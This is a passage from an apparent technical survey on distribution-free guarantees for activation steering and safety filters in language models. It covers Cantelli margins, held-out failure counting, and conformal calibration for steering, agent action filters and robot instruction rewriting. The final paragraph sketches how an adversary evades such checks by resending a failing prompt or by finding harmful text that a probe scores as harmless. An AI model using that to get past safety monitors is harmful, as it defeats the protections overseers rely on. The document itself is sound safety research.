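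On the X-rays, the same method predicted a loss of 0.146, while the actual loss was 0.128. A second version, which used measurements taken after erasure, predicted 0.153. LEACE had not fully equalised the average scores on unseen images, and when He and colleagues added the remaining difference to the second version, its error fell to 0.002. Nearly all of that version's original error therefore came from estimation, and little came from the Gaussian assumption.

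This is some evidence that Gaussian approximations work for the bulk of a linear probe's scores, at least in image networks. It is little evidence about the tails, because AUROC is not very sensitive to them. If two classes have Gaussian scores with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, the AUROC is 0.921. If 1% of the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier mixture, the AUROC falls only to 0.915, even though the Gaussian formula is then badly wrong at five standard deviations.

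## Guarantees that do not assume a distribution

The Gaussian formula can be very wrong about rare scores, so a guarantee about rare failures needs a different basis. One option is to keep using the mean and covariance, but with a margin large enough for a distribution of any shape. Another is to test the edit on texts that were not used to design it and count how often it fails.

### A margin that works for every shape

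Suppose the edited scores have standard deviation $s$ and their mean $m$ is $\kappa$ standard deviations below the boundary at zero. The standardised score $Y = (\text{score}-m)/s$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the edit fails when $Y \ge \kappa$. For any $c \ge 0$, a failure implies $(Y+c)^2 \ge (\kappa+c)^2$, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \ge \kappa) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y+c)^2]}{(\kappa+c)^2} = \frac{1+c^2}{(\kappa+c)^2}.$$

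The right-hand side is smallest at $c = 1/\kappa$, where it equals $1/(1+\kappa^2)$. The resulting bound is Cantelli's inequality, which also gave the earlier 20% limit on a probe's error rate. A distribution reaches the bound if a share $1/(1+\kappa^2)$ of the scores lies at the boundary and the rest lie $1/\kappa$ standard deviations below the mean. The example in the introduction, with 10% of scores in a small cluster three standard deviations above the mean, is this worst case for $\kappa = 3$.

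To keep the failure rate at or below $\gamma$, the margin must be $\kappa = \sqrt{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$. RADIANT's constraint then becomes

$$\vartheta + \theta^\top\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}\;\|\Sigma^{1/2}\theta\| \le 0 .$$

Only the constant has changed, so the same software can solve the problem. Optimisation researchers call this a distributionally robust chance constraint, because it covers every distribution with the given mean and covariance. *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves a version of this equivalence, so a smaller margin would fail for some distribution. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) uses such constraints to control a moving system whose state does not stay Gaussian even if it starts Gaussian. Similarly, a nonlinear layer in a language model turns Gaussian inputs into non-Gaussian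 activations.

A smaller margin is enough if the scores have a single peak. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, show how this improves Cantelli's bound. For a distribution with one peak, a factor of $4/9$ multiplies the bound on large deviations from any fixed point. The same choice of $c$ then gives

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \ge \kappa) \le \frac{4}{9(1+\kappa^2)} \quad\text{for } \kappa^2 \ge \tfrac53 .$$

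*Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) lists the resulting margins for engineers who keep power lines within their limits. The table applies the paper's formulas to a probe's scores. The middle columns give the number of standard deviations needed for each failure rate.

| What we assume about the scores | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | Highest failure rate at 15 standard deviations |
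|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.645 | 2.33 | 3.09 | $4\times10^{-51}$ |
| Symmetric with one peak | 2.11 | 4.71 | 14.9 | 0.10% |
| One peak | 2.81 | 6.59 | 21.1 | 0.20% |
| Any shape with finite variance | 4.36 | 9.95 | 31.6 | 0.44% |

The gap between the rows widens as the failure rate falls. Dropping the Gaussian assumption multiplies the margin by 2.7 at a 5% failure rate and by about 10 at 0.1%.

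*The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018) argues that assuming a single peak is realistic for most uncertainties in power grids, such as errors in wind forecasts. The assumption is riskier for probe scores, because researchers choose probe directions that separate groups of texts, and the activations RADIANT flags come from both truthful and untruthful answers. Hartigan's dip test can detect a large second peak, but it would probably miss a cluster containing one text in 200.

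### What RADIANT's margin still guarantees

If the true mean and covariance are known, Cantelli's inequality limits RADIANT's failure rate to 1 in 26 (3.8%) at $\Gamma = 5$, 1 in 101 at $\Gamma = 10$, 1 in 226 (0.44%) at $\Gamma = 15$ and 1 in 401 at $\Gamma = 20$. Every setting that Nguyen and colleagues tried therefore meets a 95% target, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Larger margins require larger edits. Suppose the mean of the flagged scores is two standard deviations above the boundary, using the standard deviation of the scores after the edit. For a 5% failure rate, the mean must move by 3.6 standard deviations if the scores are Gaussian and by 6.4 if they can have any shape. For a 1% failure rate, it must move by 4.3 if they are Gaussian and by 12 if they can have any shape.

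For RADIANT, a 95% guarantee that holds whatever the shape of the distribution could have been had at $\Gamma = 5$, where the edit was mild. A 99.9% guarantee would need $\Gamma = 31.6$, and the answers were already worse at $\Gamma = 20$.

These limits apply to one head at a time. If each of a layer's 32 heads fails at most once in 226 edits, then by Markov's inequality 11 or more fail in the same edit at most 1.3% of the time. If the chance that any head fails must stay below 5%, each head gets a tolerance of 0.16%. The margin is then about 25 if the distribution can have any shape and about 3 if it is Gaussian.

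Cantelli's bound is often far above the true failure rate. At five standard deviations it allows 1 failure in 26, while the earlier mixture with 1% of wide values fails about once in 400 cases.

### When the mean and covariance are estimates

Cantelli's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape but requires the correct mean and variance. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, a margin of 15 standard deviations is really 7.5, and the bound rises from 1 in 226 to 1 in 57. Heavy tails make such errors more likely, because a few rare values can contribute most of the variance and a sample may contain none of them.

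Nguyen and colleagues fitted their edits on answers to 326 questions. Suppose that for 0.9% of all questions, the edited score is 20 standard deviations above the mean, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the other questions. About 5% of samples of 326 questions would contain none of these rare questions. With such a sample, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.44% on the failure rate at $\Gamma = 15$, while the true rate would be 0.9%. A better estimator would not help, because the sample contains no evidence of the rare questions.

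One remedy is to allow for a range of means and covariances. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) treats three cases: the mean and covariance are both known, the mean is known and the covariance is bounded, or both are bounded. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) allows every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a chosen Gelbrich distance $\rho$ of the estimates. This distance is the square root of the transport cost formula for two Gaussians, applied to the means and covariances of distributions of any shape.

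In their control problem, the uncertainty about the moments adds a single term to the safety margin. The corresponding term for a probe is easy to derive. Errors of $a$ in the mean score and $b$ in its standard deviation satisfy $a^2 + b^2 \le \rho^2\|\theta\|^2$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their combined effect $a + \kappa b$. The constraint becomes

$$\vartheta + \theta^\top\hat\mu + \kappa\,\|\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\theta\| + \rho\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}\,\|\theta\| \le 0 .$$

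If the scores have standard deviation 1, $\theta$ has length 1 and $\rho = 0.1$, a margin of 15 grows to 16.5. However, the user would have to choose $\rho$ from the same data, which may not contain the rare values.

### Counting failures on held-out texts

Counting failures avoids estimating moments. Researchers fix the probe and the edit, apply them to $n$ new independent texts, and count the failures $k$. The exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that solves

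$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05 .$$

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate $p$ above which there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. With no failures in $n$ texts, $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and is about $3/n$. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 texts without a failure, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one text fails, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,740 texts.

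Showing that the failure rate is as low as RADIANT's figure of 1 in 226 would take 676 texts without a failure. The test half of TruthfulQA has 407 questions, so even a test with no failures could only show that the rate is below 0.74%.

The binomial formula relies on each text either failing or not. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the inequalities of Hoeffding and Bernstein, which also cover losses between 0 and 1 but can need far more data. With Hoeffding's inequality, showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 1.5 million texts, even if none fails.

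If researchers test several strengths on the same texts and keep the best, the 95% confidence no longer holds. With Bonferroni's correction for five settings, each test must use a 1% error level, which raises the number of texts needed from 2,995 to 4,603. Learn-Then-Test, a framework that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* describes, can avoid this increase by fixing the order of the tests in advance. For RADIANT, one could start at $\Gamma = 20$, move to smaller values as long as each setting passes at the 5% level, and keep the last one that passed. The chance of accepting any setting with too high a failure rate is still at most 5%, because that can only happen if the first such setting in the sequence passes its test.

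### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to choose a setting rather than to check one. It assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Suppose steering moves activations straight across a linear probe's boundary. Each of $n$ held-out texts then needs some minimum strength, and any greater strength also works. Sort these minimum strengths and choose the one in position

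$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The strength that a new text needs is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined order. It is therefore at most the chosen strength with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. With 199 texts and $\alpha = 5\%$, the chosen strength is the 190th smallest. Heavy tails do not weaken this guarantee because it depends only on the order of the strengths, whereas a single text that needs an enormous strength could greatly inflate an estimated variance.

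This argument needs only 19 texts for a 5% failure rate, compared with 59 for the binomial test, because its guarantee is weaker. The 5% is an average over all the sets of texts that researchers might have drawn. If they use the largest of the 19 strengths, there is a 38% chance that it is too low and the true failure rate is above 5%. With the largest of 59 strengths, that chance falls below 5%, by the same calculation as in the binomial test.

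Conformal risk control extends the idea to any loss that rises or falls steadily with the setting. *CORA* (2026) uses it for agents that operate a phone. A model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries out the action only if the score is at most $\tau$. The loss $L_i(\tau)$ is 1 if action $i$ is harmful and its score is at most $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The method picks the largest $\tau$ that satisfies

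$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha .$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new action.

The bound in *CORA* applies to the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out, because a blocked action has a loss of 0 and still counts in the average. *CORA* presents $\alpha = 1\%$ as meaning that at most 1% of the actions the agent takes are harmful on average. But if the agent carries out only a tenth of the proposed actions, up to 10% of the actions it takes could be harmful.

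### Deciding when to steer a robot

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, use a conformal threshold to decide whether to steer at all. They work with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They train a second model to rewrite the instruction while the robot works, for example by replacing a whole task with its next step. This steers the robot through language, without changing the VLA or editing its activations.

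New instructions can make the robot perform worse, so Jeong and colleagues train a small network to predict, from the first image and the task, how much steering will change the success rate. Without calibration, the system steers whenever the predicted change is at least zero.

To calibrate it, they run the robot in altered scenes and with reworded tasks, and keep the $m$ cases in which steering lowered the measured success rate. They sort the network's predictions for these harmful cases and set the threshold $\hat q$ to the one in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. If there are too few harmful cases for that position to exist, the system never steers. A new harmful case is equally likely to take any place among the $m+1$ predictions, so

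$$\mathbb{P}(\text{prediction} \ge \hat q \mid \text{steering is harmful}) \le \alpha .$$

As written, this requires that no two predictions are equal. If all predictions were the same, the system would always steer. Steering only when the prediction is strictly above the threshold would remove the problem.

In simulation with $\alpha = 10\%$, calibration reduced steering from 38.9% to 9.3% of harmful cases, but only from 70.2% to 67.8% of helpful ones. On a real robot arm, it reduced steering from 61.1% to 2.2% of harmful cases. The robot's overall success rate in simulation was 70.9% when the system always steered, 75.0% with the uncalibrated rule and 76.0% with the calibrated one. Most of the gain in success therefore came from having the option not to steer, and calibration mainly made the rate of harmful steering predictable.

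The guarantee limits the share of harmful cases that the system steers, but the share of its steers that are harmful can still rise if harmful cases become more common. The published rates imply that about 44% of the simulated cases were harmful and that 10% of the calibrated system's steers were harmful. If 80% of cases were harmful and the system steered harmful and harmless cases at the same rates as before, about 35% of its steers would be harmful, and the guarantee would still hold.

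The calibration and test episodes came from random splits of the same set of conditions, so the results support the guarantee for new episodes of familiar kinds. Jeong and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only when new disturbances follow the calibration distribution.

The network that predicts the benefit in this method takes the final hidden state of the instruction-writing model as input, so it is a nonlinear probe on activations. Its guarantee holds whatever distribution those activations have. The proof also does not depend on how the steering works, so one could compare a language model's answers with and without a steering vector, label the cases in which the vector made them worse, and calibrate a probe in the same way.

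### Methods close to calibrated activation steering

Nobody seems to have published a conformal guarantee for activation steering, but several methods come close. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) intervenes in how a language model chooses its output. Its theorem about how often it intervenes requires exact values that are not available in practice, so it calibrates the intervention rate with conformal risk control. Limiting interventions helps preserve normal behaviour, but it does not limit how often harmful text gets through.

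Dalili and colleagues edit activations, but weaken the edit when a prompt looks unfamiliar. They rank how unusual its activation is against those of held-out prompts. Above a chosen rank, the edit's strength falls steadily, reaching zero if the new activation is more unusual than all the held-out ones. By the rank argument, with 999 exchangeable held-out prompts, the method switches steering off for at most 1 ordinary prompt in 1,000. This guarantee limits only how often the edit is wrongly stopped, and steering could still do harm on familiar prompts.

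*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a changed model may depart from a safe one. It caps the probability of each output at $\beta$ times the safe model's probability, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and uses held-out data to choose $\beta$. If no output is more than twice as likely after rescaling as it is under the safe model, and the safe model causes harm 0.5% of the time, the changed model can cause harm at most 1% of the time, even before calibration. In principle, the changed model could be a steered version of the safe one, but people often steer a model because the unsteered version is not safe enough.

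### Settings that change the data

Calibrating a steering strength is harder than calibrating a filter, because each strength produces different text. Labels for the unsteered model's answers do not show how often the steered model fails.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) solves a version of this problem for false statements. A second model scores each answer, and the method samples either an answer that scores at least $\tau$ or an explicit refusal. Raising $\tau$ therefore changes the distribution of answers and can increase the error rate. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct answer that scores 0.6 or a wrong one that scores 0.7, and refuses only when neither reaches $\tau$. The error rate is 50% when $\tau$ is 0.5, 100% when it is 0.65, and zero when it is 0.75, because the model then refuses.

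They draw 20 answers per prompt from the ordinary model and compute the error rate $\hat H_i(\tau)$ among the surviving answers to prompt $i$ for every threshold. They then replace it with the highest error rate at that threshold or any stricter one,

$$\bar H_i(\tau) = \sup_{\tau'\ge\tau}\hat H_i(\tau'),$$

which can only fall as $\tau$ rises. Conformal risk control then picks the smallest $\tau$ with $\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_i \bar H_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$. The guarantee requires exchangeable prompts and is exact when the final answer comes from a fresh set of 20 drawn in the same way. For sampling from the model's full distribution, it holds only in the limit of many draws.

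In tests on biographies and mathematics problems with Llama-3.3-70B, error rates stayed within their targets. But refusals count as correct, so a method can meet a strict target by refusing often. On biographies, the method's answers, excluding refusals, were slightly less likely to be error-free than those of an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims.

For activation steering, researchers could run every held-out prompt at every candidate strength and label all the outputs. The guarantee would then require only that the prompts be exchangeable. Taking the worst result over all greater strengths may not work, because very strong steering damages the text. Testing the strengths in a fixed order avoids this problem because it does not require the failure rate to fall steadily as strength increases.

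Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's safe behaviour. For each of 5,000 safety examples, let $d_i$ be the increase in the loss on the desired safe answer. They require that at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples have $d_i$ above a limit $\tau$. A low average $d_i$ would not ensure this, because many small values can keep the average low despite a few large ones.

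A yes-or-no count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a function that is never smaller, $\max(1+\beta(d_i-\tau),\,0)$. In their main experiments, $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, and the constraint simplifies to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max(d_i, 0) \le 0.005 .$$

This again limits an average, so by Markov's inequality at most 5% of the examples can exceed 0.1. Unlike in an ordinary average, improvements on some examples cannot cancel losses on others.

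The constraint does not assume a distribution, but it covers only the 5,000 training examples. Training also estimates the constraint from small batches, and Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the resulting noise can cause violations. A claim about new prompts would still require counting violations on held-out data.

### Conditions that remain

Distribution-free guarantees assume that the held-out data and the deployment data are exchangeable, instead of assuming that activations are Gaussian, and this assumption can fail too. If 3% of prompts after deployment come from a source that the held-out data did not cover, the failure rate can rise by almost 3 percentage points, far more than a 0.1% guarantee allows. Changing the model, the system prompt, the layer or the steering vector also requires new calibration data.

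Tokens within a text are not exchangeable, since the first token often has massive activations and later ones usually do not. The steps of an agent's task have a similar problem. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which trains a small model to hand difficult steps to a larger one, notes that it does not check exchangeability across steps, which a conformal guarantee would require. Counting each whole text or task as one trial avoids the problem but leaves far fewer trials.

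The guarantee also depends on how accurate the labels are. If an automatic judge catches 80% of harmful texts, showing that it flags fewer than 0.1% of outputs only shows that fewer than 0.125% are harmful. If the judge never flags polite threats, testing more texts will not reveal them.

Most of these guarantees are averages over inputs. A method that fails on 1% of all prompts could still fail on half of the Welsh prompts, if those make up 2% of the total. Researchers can calibrate separately for groups they have thought of, as Jeong and colleagues did for harmful cases, but each group then needs enough data. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate for Welsh is below 1% would take 299 Welsh prompts without a failure.

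An adversary can break any guarantee that is an average over inputs by finding one prompt on which the method fails and sending it repeatedly. The failure rate on those requests is then close to 100%. LiSeCo's limit on the probe's score would still hold, because it applies to every activation, but the attacker could look for harmful text that the probe scores as harmless.
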